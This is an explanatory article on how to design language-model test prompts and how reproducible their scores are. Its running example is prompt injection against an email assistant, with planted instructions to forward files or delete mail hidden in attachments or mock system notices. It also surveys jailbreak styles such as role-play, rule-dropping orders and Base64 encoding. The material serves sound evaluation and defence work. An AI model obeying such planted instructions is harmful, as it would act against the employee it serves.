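# Fixed, combinatorial, sampled and adaptive test prompts for language models, and how reproducible each is

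## Four kinds of test prompt and three kinds of reproducibility

The usual way to find out how a language model behaves is to send it text, called a test prompt, and read its response. Developers do this before releasing a model, companies before building a product on one, and outside researchers to check the claims of both. Testers may write prompts by hand, generate them from a table of options, draw them at random from a large collection, or let an attacker compose them while reading the model's answers. The choice affects what a score means and whether anyone else can reproduce it.

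### A test run from start to finish

Suppose a company has built an email assistant on a language model. The assistant reads an employee's inbox, summarises messages and can send mail. The company worries about prompt injection, in which an outsider sends a message containing a hidden instruction and the assistant follows it as if the employee had given it.

To test for this, the tester needs a harness, which is the code that assembles prompts, calls the model, keeps the state of the conversation and reads the replies. The harness first assembles a test prompt, the full text that the model receives for one trial: the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request for a summary, and the incoming message with the planted instruction. It sends this to the target, the model or system under test, which some papers call the defender or the victim. The target returns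 a reply, including any actions it takes. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a simple rule (did a message go out to the planted address?), a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The harness computes a score from these judgements. For attacks, the score is usually the attack success rate, or ASR.

ASR can be calculated per goal or per attempt, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose an attacker has ten goals, such as getting a particular file forwarded, and can make up to 20 attempts at each, stopping when one succeeds. If the attacker achieves six goals after an average of ten attempts each and fails at the other four after 20 attempts each, the ASR is 60% by goal and about 4% by attempt (6 out of 140). The cap of 20 is the attempt budget, the maximum number of target replies the attacker may obtain for one goal. An ASR is nearly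 impossible to interpret if it is published without its unit and attempt budget.

The estimand is the real-world quantity that the tester wants the score to estimate. The company might want to know how often hostile mail will take over the assistant in ordinary use, or whether a determined attacker can take it over at all. A test that estimates one of these well may provide almost no information about the other.

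### Four designs

The designs differ in whether the exact text of every prompt exists before the run starts and in what determines that text, which can be an author, a rule for crossing factors, a random draw, or the target model's replies.

An author finalizes the full text of fixed prompts before the run. For the email assistant, the tester writes 40 messages, hides an instruction in each, and stores them with the system prompt and the employee's request. Everyone who runs the test sends those 40 messages, character for character. A person or a language model can write fixed prompts, as long as nobody changes them afterwards.

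Combinatorial prompts come from a rule that crosses chosen factors, each with a list of values. The tester might list three things the planted instruction could ask for (forward a file, delete a message, move an appointment), three places to hide it (the body, a quoted earlier message, an attachment), three ways to present it (a plain request, a mock system notice, a foreign language) and two requests by the employee (summarise, draft a reply). Crossing everything gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 prompts. The lists and the template determine all 54, so anyone who has both can write them out in advance.

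Sampled prompts are drawn at random from a population that the tester defines. The company might draw 200 messages from all those its mail filter quarantined last year for containing a planted instruction, or it might write a generator that produces such messages and run it 200 times. The exact text need not exist before the draw, but the population must already be defined, so that the score on the 200 messages can be used to estimate the rate across the whole population.

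Adaptive adversarial prompts are written only during the run. An attacker, who may be a person, a program or a language model, sends a message, sees how the assistant responds, and uses that to write the next one, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Unclear cases can be classified by asking whether the target would have received the same prompts if it had replied differently. If not, the test is adaptive. If so, the prompts form a static suite, which is fixed, combinatorial or sampled depending on whether an author, a rule or a random draw determined them.

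### Cases near the borders

A random sample becomes a fixed set once the tester saves it to disk. The first score is still an estimate for the population, because the messages were drawn from it at random. But a second team that reruns the file learns only how much the target's behaviour varies on those 200 messages. To learn how much the score depended on which messages were drawn, the team has to draw a new sample.

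The saved prompts of an adaptive run also become a fixed set when someone resends them unchanged, which is called a frozen replay. If the tester saved only the messages that worked against the original target, the set is biased against that model, and comparing its score with a new model's will make the new model look better than it should.

Part of a grid can be either combinatorial or sampled, depending on how the tester chooses it. The tester can pick nine of the 54 messages above so that every pair of values still occurs. Those nine remain combinatorial because the tester chose them by a rule. If the tester instead draws nine of the 54 at random, they are a sample, and the grid is its population.

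*LivingArena* (2026) describes computerised adaptive testing, familiar from school and admissions examinations, as selecting items from a calibrated pool using how informative each item is and a running estimate of the target's ability. The test is adaptive because the target's earlier answers affect which items it meets, even though every item exists beforehand. It is not adversarial, because items are chosen to measure the target's ability as precisely as possible, not to make it fail. In *LivingArena*'s own tournaments, one model uses another's past results to compose new questions, with no fixed pool, and can follow up on a weakness it has exposed. These tournaments are fully adaptive and adversarial in spirit, although they look for gaps in knowledge rather than misbehaviour.

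Adaptive random testing, an older technique from software engineering, is mostly not adaptive in this sense, despite its name. The program draws some candidate inputs at random and runs the one farthest from the inputs it has already run. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes a version that admits only candidates that differ from every earlier test case in every coordinate. Each choice depends on earlier inputs but not on the target's replies, so the tester could compute the whole sequence before calling the target at all.

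*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) makes distance-based selection of test inputs adaptive with a small change. It measures distance only from inputs that the target has already passed, where passing means a correct answer in at least half of the repeated runs. The target's replies therefore determine which input comes next, and new inputs may resemble old failures. Over 46 prompt templates, ordering the inputs by one such distance revealed failures earlier than random order did, by 7.24% on average on a standard measure of detection speed and by 34.3% at best. On one deduction task it did clearly worse than random order, scoring 35.6 against 49.9. The method only reorders inputs from an existing pool and doesn't write new ones.

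An attack optimised on one model and reused on another is adaptive for the first and fixed for the second. A team that tunes its attacks on a freely downloadable model and reports the ASR on a commercial product has run a fixed suite against the product, however much computing the tuning took.

The most contentious case is a fixed attack whose author knew the defence. Security researchers often call an attack adaptive when its designer had the particular defence in mind. The sorting rule counts this case as fixed, because someone who reads the mail filter's documentation, writes 40 messages to slip past it and stores them will send the same 40 whatever the assistant does. Such a set may well be much harder than one written without knowledge of the defence, so a report should mention the author's knowledge separately. If the author tried out drafts on the defended assistant and kept the ones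 that worked, the drafting was adaptive and the stored file is a frozen replay.

In a conversation, a tester can script every user turn in advance, but the full prompt at turn three also contains the target's replies to turns one and two, which vary. The sorting rule therefore applies to what the tester contributes. A script is static even though the full prompt at a later turn may never occur twice. A simulated user that responds to the target's replies is adaptive, and it is adversarial only if it is designed to produce a failure.

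### How published schemes divide the field

The four names are not standard, and existing taxonomies divide tests differently. The fullest taxonomy of test cases is by Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*. They describe a test case by four facets: the software under test, the goal, the oracles (the software-testing term for what a judge does) and the inputs. They distinguish text inputs from images, human from machine origin, and structured from unstructured data. They also list operators for varying an input, some of which change its meaning. They note that in systems with several turns, later inputs often depend on earlier outputs, but they treat this as a difficulty for substituting values into templates and do not classify tests by it.

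A worked example by Dobslaw and colleagues shows how the two schemes fit together. For a system that sorts software issue reports into four classes, they ask for at least 50 items per class, exactly three harmless formatting variants of every item, and two near-miss paraphrases for a fifth of the items. The minimum is therefore 200 items, 600 variants and 80 near misses. The 200 items are a fixed set, and the 600 variants are combinatorial because they cross those items with a list of edits. The targets also define coverage, the share of a stated set of cases, factor combinations or attack types that the prompts exercise. None of the six open-source testing frameworks that the team examined had a feature for measuring coverage or could combine repeated runs of the same input into one verdict.

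Work on safety testing tends to divide tests into two kinds. *SSP-Bench* (2026) contrasts static benchmarks, which are fixed collections reused across generations of models, with dynamic evaluation, which generates fresh instances within the same domain. Fresh instances are useful partly because a public, unchanging set can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test. But each new instance needs a reliable label that does not come from the models under evaluation, and a loosely constrained generator can drift out of the domain. The word "dynamic" can also mislead, because a generator that never uses the target's replies produces sampled or combinatorial prompts, and such a test belongs with the static suites. It addresses contamination but doesn't show what would happen if someone kept pressing at the points where the target had begun to yield.

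### What another team can repeat

A test can be reproducible in at least three ways. Input reproducibility means that others can rebuild the same prompts. Result reproducibility means that they can get the same score within its stated error. Conclusion reproducibility means that they can reach the same conclusion with their own prompts. For example, a second team might rebuild the 54 messages of the grid (input), run them and get an ASR inside the published interval (result), then write new messages and again find that the assistant obeys instructions in attachments more often than those in message bodies (conclusion).

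This section uses new labels because the old ones have conflicting meanings. Laboratory scientists have long used "repeatability" for agreement under the same conditions over a short time, and "reproducibility" for agreement when staff, equipment or laboratory change. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces how computational scientists, beginning with the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, gave "reproducibility" the nearly opposite sense of running the same software on the same data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, at first followed laboratory usage. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other fields, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (ACM, 2020) explains. Badges that papers earned before the change still have the old meaning.

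| Usage | Another team, original materials | Another team or study, new materials or data |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, in Plesser | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM before the 2020 change, in Plesser | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) agrees with current ACM usage and adds generalizability, the extent to which results hold in other contexts or populations. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), however, use the terms differently in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, which discusses language models as research tools. They use replicability for the same data, code and model, and reproducibility for the same model on new data. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses repeatability only for researchers repeating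 their own computation.

The confusion can mislead readers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses repeatability for reruns of an identical prompt and reproducibility for reworded versions of a question. On 15 questions about H5N1 influenza, GPT-5 scored 0.932 for consistency across reruns and 0.962 across rewordings. Under the laboratory definitions, results could not be more reproducible than repeatable, because the variance between laboratories adds to the variance within each one: s<sub>R</sub>² = s<sub>r</sub>² + s<sub>L</sub>², where s<sub>R</sub> is the reproducibility standard deviation, s<sub>r</sub> the repeatability standard deviation and s<sub>L</sub>² the variance between laboratories. A reader who assumed those definitions would suspect an error, although the study measured something else.

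Result reproducibility corresponds to what the ACM and the National Academies now call reproducibility, and conclusion reproducibility to what they call replicability. Input reproducibility is a precondition that both organizations assume in their definitions. It is closest to what Steven Goodman and colleagues call "methods reproducibility", a term Plesser recommends. That means providing enough detail about procedures and data for someone to repeat them exactly. Input reproducibility needs its own name here because an adaptive test can lack it and still support a sound conclusion.

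*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) draws a similar distinction based on an experiment's results. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw outputs agree, analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if only the final conclusion agrees. For a language model, the raw outputs are the replies, and scoring them is the analysis. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) treats these degrees as parallel to Goodman's terms. Gundersen also notes that an experiment is easier to repeat when the first team shares more, but that repeating it with the same code and data confirms the finding only for that code and data. Working from a written description alone is harder for a second team, but if its results agree, they are stronger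 evidence for the finding.

Most models answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so reproducing a score should not require identical replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates three standards, each with its own acceptance test: identical tokens, a task score within a tolerance, and aggregate figures that agree within a declared interval over repeated runs. It assigns the interval standard to research claims. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera likewise count a replication as successful when it recovers the same distribution of results. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a fixed random seed can support an exact replay but does not measure variation over prompts, replies or judge calls. The prompts, however, are text that a second team can check byte by byte.

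The record so far is poor. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. For 13 of the studies, the materials were too incomplete or would not run, so reproduction failed at or near the input stage. They ran the other five repeatedly to check whether the published figures fell inside a 95% interval. Two seemed to reproduce only in part, and three did not reproduce. The sample is small, covers one provider and contains no attack tests, but it shows that stored materials do not guarantee a stable score when the provider can alter the model behind the interface. Angermeir and colleagues note that their study fits neither ACM term, because the measuring system may have changed in the meantime.

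The table shows what each design can offer if the testers do their work well. Every entry on results applies when the same version of the target is still available and the judge has not changed.

| Design | Input | Result | Conclusion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Complete, if the full text is stored, including system prompt and documents | Same score within the target's run-to-run variation | Unknown until another team writes its own set | The listed cases, and no known share of anything wider unless the author states one |
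| Combinatorial | Complete, given the lists, the templates and the selection rule | As for fixed prompts | Testable factor by factor, with new wording for the same values | Countable: the share of listed values or combinations that occur |
| Sampled | Complete if the sample is saved, or if the generator, its settings and the random seed reproduce it; otherwise only the population | Same score within sampling error on a new draw, plus run-to-run variation | Good for the same population, open for any other | In proportion to frequency, so rare cases may be missing |
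| Adaptive adversarial | The log preserves the prompts afterwards; a fresh run produces others | Similar scores over many repeated runs, with the same attacker and budget | Strong for "it can be broken", weak for "it holds" | Dense where the target is weak, with no share known in advance |

The entry for conclusions in the last row is lopsided because a successful attack establishes more than a failed one. If the judge was right about it, a single success establishes that an attacker can take over the email assistant, and a second team can confirm this with entirely different messages. An attacker who fails in 20 attempts shows only that this attacker failed with this budget. If a second team's attacker also fails, the evidence that the assistant is secure grows stronger only to the extent that the new attacker was at least as capable and tried something different.

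## Fixed prompts: writing, freezing and rerunning a set

A fixed set is the easiest kind of test to repeat because every prompt is written before the first run. But it becomes less useful the more it is used, because anyone who has seen the prompts can prepare for them.

### The claim, the categories and the prompts

Work on a fixed set starts with a written claim. For the email assistant, a usable claim would be that version 3, running with its current system prompt, does not forward files when an incoming message tells it to. "It is safe" would be too broad, because no list of 40 messages could establish it. With the narrower claim, the tester can tell which messages belong in the set and what counts as a failure.

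The tester then lists the categories the set must cover. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for this step for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The method is version 0.7 of the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared tests for AI systems. It classifies a prompt by how it tries to manipulate the model, regardless of the harm it asks for. In some prompts, the user orders the model to drop its rules or play an unrestricted character. In others, the user rewords or misspells a harmful request so that filters miss it, encodes it, for example in Base64, or buries it among harmless instructions.

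Every prompt must belong to exactly one category, and each split in the scheme uses a single criterion, so two people sorting the same prompt independently should put it in the same category. Without these rules, one prompt could count towards two categories and inflate the coverage, and two teams could put different attacks under the same category name. Maple and colleagues also point out that a model can appear to improve between two releases of a benchmark when only the mix of attacks has changed.

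These rules narrow what the benchmark can cover. Maple and colleagues exclude prompts that combine several techniques when none dominates, although a real attacker has no reason to avoid combining them. The benchmark also excludes multi-turn attacks, attacks in other languages, and instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs. The scheme therefore doesn't cover the email assistant's main risk. A team testing the assistant could borrow the placement rules but would have to write its own categories.

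MLCommons published the method without scores and stressed in its announcement that this was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues explain that a judge can be accurate on average but fail systematically on particular attacks, and that they had not yet analysed the judges attack by attack. Their procedure runs the plain harmful requests and then the disguised versions on the same system, to measure how much less safe the system becomes under attack.

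Once the categories are settled, the tester writes or collects the prompts. A language model can help. To produce its safety prompts, *SSP-Bench* gives a model existing attack collections and reports of real AI incidents, and instructs it to write new, direct requests of one to three sentences that cover the same harms.

Each prompt also needs a description of a correct reply, written before anyone sees the replies. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for automated attack testing, each of the 45 starting prompts has a description of the expected behaviour and a reference answer. The descriptions are specific enough to check, such as "exactly 3 sentences" instead of "a brief summary". Fifteen of the prompts were added after a pilot run to target weaknesses it had revealed. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but a report should mention it because it probably makes the set harder for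 models similar to the one in the pilot.

Someone who did not write the prompts should then review them, checking that each fits its category, is not a near-duplicate of another, and has an expected reply that a judge can grade against. Combinatorial prompts are used to measure how much the score depends on wording, since this can't be determined from a set with one wording per case.

### Freezing the text and the harness

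To freeze a set, the tester stores the prompts along with the system prompt, the documents, the harness code, the model settings (such as the maximum reply length) and the judge with its instructions, and gives each a version number. The tester also records each file's checksum, a short string computed from the contents that changes if a single character does. Checksums are especially useful for attack prompts, because some attacks insert invisible characters or swap letters for look-alikes, and ordinary text-processing software can undo these changes without anyone noticing.

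During the run, the harness stores every raw reply, with the time and any version identifier the provider returns. A team that keeps only the scores cannot tell whether a change in scores came from the target or the judge.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did much of this on a large scale in *Thomson*, their report on a language model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal and other professional work. For its safety test, they used version 0.120.19 of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models. They generated 2,590 prompts with another model, GLM-5.2, and took 1,277 more unchanged from public datasets. They then turned some of these 3,867 base prompts into 7,300 variants by applying rules such as wrapping a prompt in a jailbreak template or encoding it in Base64. This gave them 11,167 cases per target.

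GLM-5.2 wrote the prompts with random sampling, so running the generator again would produce different ones, and only the stored file makes the inputs reproducible. The harness saved each target's replies and computed their checksums before sending them to the judge, which was also GLM-5.2, in a fixed configuration. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, because nobody can freeze those before the target responds.

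The table shows the share of cases that each model passed. The last column shows the reasoning results with each of the seven risk categories weighted equally.

| Target | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, categories weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.55% | 95.93% | 97.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.74% | 93.62% | 95.9% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 90.17% | 93.35% | 95.4% |
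| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 88.90% | 81.11% | 83.9% |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 78.82% | 78.83% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored almost eight points lower when it reasoned before answering, although the prompts and the judge were the same in both modes. Switching the mode also changed other generation settings and the token allowance, so the score reflects the whole configuration, not just the model. The mix of prompts also affects the result. Harmful-content prompts supply 4,190 of the cases and prompts about politics only 450, and weighting the categories equally reverses the last two places in the ranking.

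Chen and colleagues used GLM-5.2 to grade other models' replies as well as its own, and did not check its labels against human judgement. They warn against treating the results as a general safety certification.

### Why the same prompts give different scores

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this setting as deterministic "at least theoretically", but in practice replies can still differ between runs.

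The trouble comes from rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs) store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many requests the software handles together (the batch size). The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies diverge from that point.

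Yuan and colleagues measured how much this changes scores. They ran four openly downloadable models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding, in 12 hardware configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation across the 12 configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in 32-bit.

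The difference between the two benchmarks comes largely from their size. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Reply length also matters, because a long chain of reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. Two models that answer without such reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME. None of these benchmarks contains attacks. A safety test with several hundred prompts and short replies should be closer to the one-point figure, but confirming this requires rerunning the test.

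Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities by running each configuration 50 times on four types of GPU, with batches of 2 to 16 requests. Most probabilities hardly changed between runs. The large variations occurred for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and they grew with batch size. Variation was nearly the same on all four GPUs and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues used one GPU at a time and regard their figures as a lower bound.

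In an attack test, the prompts most likely to change verdict between runs should therefore be the ones the target is about as likely to refuse as to comply with. A target that refuses almost every prompt with high probability will have a steadier score than one that is often about as likely to comply as to refuse. The tester can control the batch size on their own machines but not on a commercial service, where requests from other customers may share the batch.

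Commercial services add a larger uncertainty because providers may install new versions behind an unchanged model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. OpenAI warns that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time. It returns a "system fingerprint" that is easy to record and helps users notice some changes, but they can't use it to go back to the earlier system.

The judge can also change the score when the replies stay the same. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a commercial model at temperature zero judged the same outputs six times, and the share it labelled harmful varied by up to 1.3 percentage points. The study used a model name without a version number, so a later team might get a different judge.

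Raising the judge's temperature has a far greater effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. The success rate of one attack method, Crescendo, fell from 86% with the judge at temperature zero to 32% at temperature one. The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the rate fell in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge.

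Replacing the judge is different from rerunning it. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports verdicts from two judges on the same 400 replies. One judge labelled 62 unsafe and the other 49, which would give attack success rates of 15.5% and 12.25%. They agreed on only 36 of the unsafe replies, so they disagreed about individual replies much more than the totals suggest.

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs with random sampling and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if a team can do only one greedy run. The 32-bit option is usually unavailable for a hosted model, so repeated runs are the practical choice. Running the whole set three to five times on the first day gives a rough idea of how much the score varies without any deliberate change.

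### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

The main statistical advantage of a fixed set is that two versions of a target can answer the same prompts. Suppose the company revises its assistant and runs 500 prompts on both versions. The old version passes 400 and the new one 415. The new version fixes 30 of the old failures but fails 15 prompts that the old one passed, for a net gain of 15 out of 500, or 3 percentage points.

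A paired comparison uses only the prompts whose verdict changed. With *b* prompts fixed, *c* prompts newly failed and *n* prompts in all, the standard error of the gain is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(45 − 0.45) / 500 ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the analyst ignores the pairing and treats the two runs as independent samples with about 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the gain is then about −2 to 8 points, compared with about 0.4 to 5.6 in the paired analysis. Only the paired interval excludes zero, so the unpaired analysis leaves open whether there was an improvement. Without pairing, each version would need about 1,800 prompts to reach the same precision as the paired analysis.

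Pairing helps because prompts differ in difficulty. The 455 prompts on which both versions got the same result provide no evidence of which version is better, but they add most of the noise when the two scores are treated separately. Pairing requires the verdict for each prompt, so if a team publishes only its total, nobody else can make a paired comparison with its results. Maple and colleagues' procedure allows the same analysis, with each plain request paired with its disguised version.

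The 45 changed verdicts include some that would have changed anyway. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into the part due to which questions are in the set and the part due to randomness in the model's answers. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second part, but that part is typically the larger one in paired comparisons, so extra runs are well worth doing. In one of the paper's examples, pairing and averaging together reduced the noise by a factor of three to six.

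A useful check is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which both samples come from the same model, so any reported difference must be false. If the company runs the old assistant twice and the analysis often shows a "significant" change, the error bars are too narrow or something in the harness has changed. Error bars that are too narrow seem to be common. The paper cites Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

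Results on variants of the same prompt are often not independent. For example, a model that refuses a request will often refuse it in Base64 too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The Thomson corpus also contains variants of base prompts. Treating its 11,167 cases as independent gives a standard error of 0.28 points for a pass rate of 90%. The standard error would be 0.56 points if all the variants of a base prompt always passed or failed together. The true figure is probably in between. The gap of 0.27 points between GLM-5.2 and Thomson-1.0-Large in reasoning mode is too small to rank them without a paired analysis.

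These standard errors treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, and whether that is reasonable depends on how the author chose the prompts. They also leave out anything that affects a whole run, such as an unannounced model update between the two runs. Running both versions on the same day, with their prompts interleaved, reduces that risk.

### How a fixed set loses its value

The most familiar problem is contamination, in which published prompts and answers enter the training data of later models. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping their own benchmarks, although they do not measure how much it has inflated public scores. A third of the base prompts in their safety corpus come from public datasets, so the corpus is also partly exposed to contamination.

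A set also stops being useful when nearly every model passes it. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that tests, among other things, whether models refuse harmless requests, makes up one category of the Thomson corpus. In reasoning mode, the five targets failed one, one, two, three and seven of its prompts. With so few failures, run-to-run variation could reorder most of the targets. The models may have learned the skill or trained on the prompts, and the pass rate would be high either way.

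Developers can also tune a model to a set without training on it. If they try 50 changes and keep whichever scores best, some of the gain will be specific to those prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which an AI system searches for ways to correct faults in other models, guards against this by hiding one benchmark from the system. The system tries to improve scores on three to five other benchmarks, and the hidden one serves as the final check. The visible jailbreak benchmark wraps its requests in three different attacks, so a fix for one is not enough. If the visible score rises and the hidden one stays flat, the improvement is mostly specific to the visible benchmarks. Developers can tune a model in the same way to attacks saved from an earlier adaptive run and kept as a regression set.

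A fixed prompt set with skewed coverage can give misleading results from its first use. Maple and colleagues argue that well-publicised styles, such as role-play, dominate informal collections, while less visible techniques are scarce. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), one model's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.83% for one method and 77.08% for another. The same model would have an ASR of about 16% on a set with 80 prompts of the weaker attack and 20 of the stronger, and about 62% if those proportions were reversed. The mix can also decide which model looks safer. A second model in the study had an ASR of only 5% on the stronger attack, but on another method, AutoDAN, the two models were close, at 22.92% and 25.83%. Reporting each category separately avoids most of this problem, provided that the report also names the missing categories.

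### Private sets and refreshed items

Keeping test items secret is the usual protection against contamination, but it is incomplete. Chen and colleagues maintain 20 internal benchmarks with more than 11,000 items that subject experts prepared. They describe such benchmarks as immune to contamination and saturation, because the owner holds the items and can replace them. The claim about contamination is too strong, because they had to send test questions to other companies' servers to compare their model with commercial ones. Keeping those questions out of training data therefore depends partly on those companies. The owner's own developers can also tune to the set, even if outsiders can't see it.

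Keeping a test private makes it less reproducible, because outsiders cannot rebuild its inputs, rerun it, or check whether the prompts fit their categories. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues propose describing the attack techniques publicly and releasing the prompts under access controls to qualified auditors and participants. Their main aim is to prevent misuse, but restricted access should also slow contamination. The owner of a private set can also publish its checksum before testing, so that an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody altered it after seeing the results.

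Replacing items helps against both contamination and saturation, and a model can write the new ones cheaply, as in *SSP-Bench*. But scores on the new and old sets are not directly comparable, since a lower score might only mean that the new prompts are harder. Teams can reduce this problem by replacing part of the set at a time. If 100 of 500 prompts change, a paired comparison still works on the other 400, although with a larger standard error. The team should also run the old and new sets on the same target at the changeover. If the target is a commercial model, this has to happen before the provider withdraws it.

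## Combinatorial prompts: crossing factors and choosing combinations

The email assistant may ignore an instruction planted in the body of a message but obey the same instruction in an attachment, or in French. Combinatorial prompts test for this by varying several features of a prompt according to a plan.

### Factors, levels and the renderer

A factor's levels are the values it can take. In the email assistant's grid, the planted instruction's action, hiding place and presentation had three levels each, and the employee's request had two. If the tester adds a third request, to list the day's tasks, the grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 prompts for each sample inbox, or 1,620 prompts for 20 inboxes.

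A template is a text with a gap for each factor, and the renderer is the code that fills the gaps. The renderer should be deterministic, so that the same task and settings always produce exactly the same text. The tester can then rebuild a prompt from a short record such as "inbox 7, forward, attachment, foreign language, summarise", as long as they also keep the inboxes, the lists of levels, the template and the version of the renderer.

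This property can be lost if the renderer calls a translation service for the foreign-language level, because the service may return different text next month. The tester should therefore translate each instruction once and store the result. Edits that choose words at random cause a different problem, because in a short text they may choose none and leave the prompt unchanged. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, had this problem when they tested models that answer questions about images. They degraded the images and misspelled the questions, and the 661,500 inputs planned for each model included only 384,069 distinct ones. A harness should compare the rendered prompts and count duplicates once.

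Software testers developed the approach from the statistical design of experiments, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe in *Combinatorial Testing* (2012). In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, an influential early version for language software. It arranges tests in a grid of capabilities (handling negation, for example) against types of test, and produces many cases by filling templates from word lists. One type, the invariance test, changes something that should not matter, such as a person's name, and checks that the output stays the same.

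### Nine prompts instead of 81

Running all 81 combinations for every inbox may cost too much, especially if each prompt needs several runs. The nine prompts below are a smaller selection.

| Prompt | Action | Hiding place | Presentation | Employee's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward a file | body | plain request | summarise |
| 2 | forward a file | quoted message | mock system notice | draft a reply |
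| 3 | forward a file | attachment | foreign language | list tasks |
| 4 | delete a message | body | mock system notice | list tasks |
| 5 | delete a message | quoted message | foreign language | summarise |
| 6 | delete a message | attachment | plain request | draft a reply |
| 7 | move an appointment | body | foreign language | draft a reply |
| 8 | move an appointment | quoted message | plain request | list tasks |
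| 9 | move an appointment | attachment | mock system notice | summarise |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their levels, each exactly once. Four factors form six pairs of columns, so the selection covers all 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of levels. Statisticians call such a table an orthogonal array. No smaller selection could cover every pair, because any two three-level factors have nine pairs of levels and each row covers only one of them.

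Coverage falls quickly for larger combinations. There are four ways to choose three factors, and each choice has 27 combinations of levels, giving 108 three-way combinations. Each of the nine prompts contains four of them, so the array covers 36, or one third. It covers nine of the 81 four-way combinations. If the tester assigns the levels to the array at random, a particular four-way combination has a one in nine chance of being included. The nine prompts will therefore probably miss a failure that occurs only when an attachment contains a mock system notice in reply to one particular request for one particular action. A different array covers every three-way combination but needs 27 prompts, three times as many.

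### What t-way coverage promises

A covering array of strength *t* is a list of tests that contains every combination of levels for any *t* factors at least once. The nine prompts have strength two, which testers also call pairwise or 2-way coverage. When *t* equals the number of factors, the array is the full grid.

The case for stopping at a low strength comes mainly from research at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and almost none needed more than six. If every failure in a system depends on at most *t* factors, testing all *t*-way combinations will trigger every failure that the full grid would. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within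 reason!".

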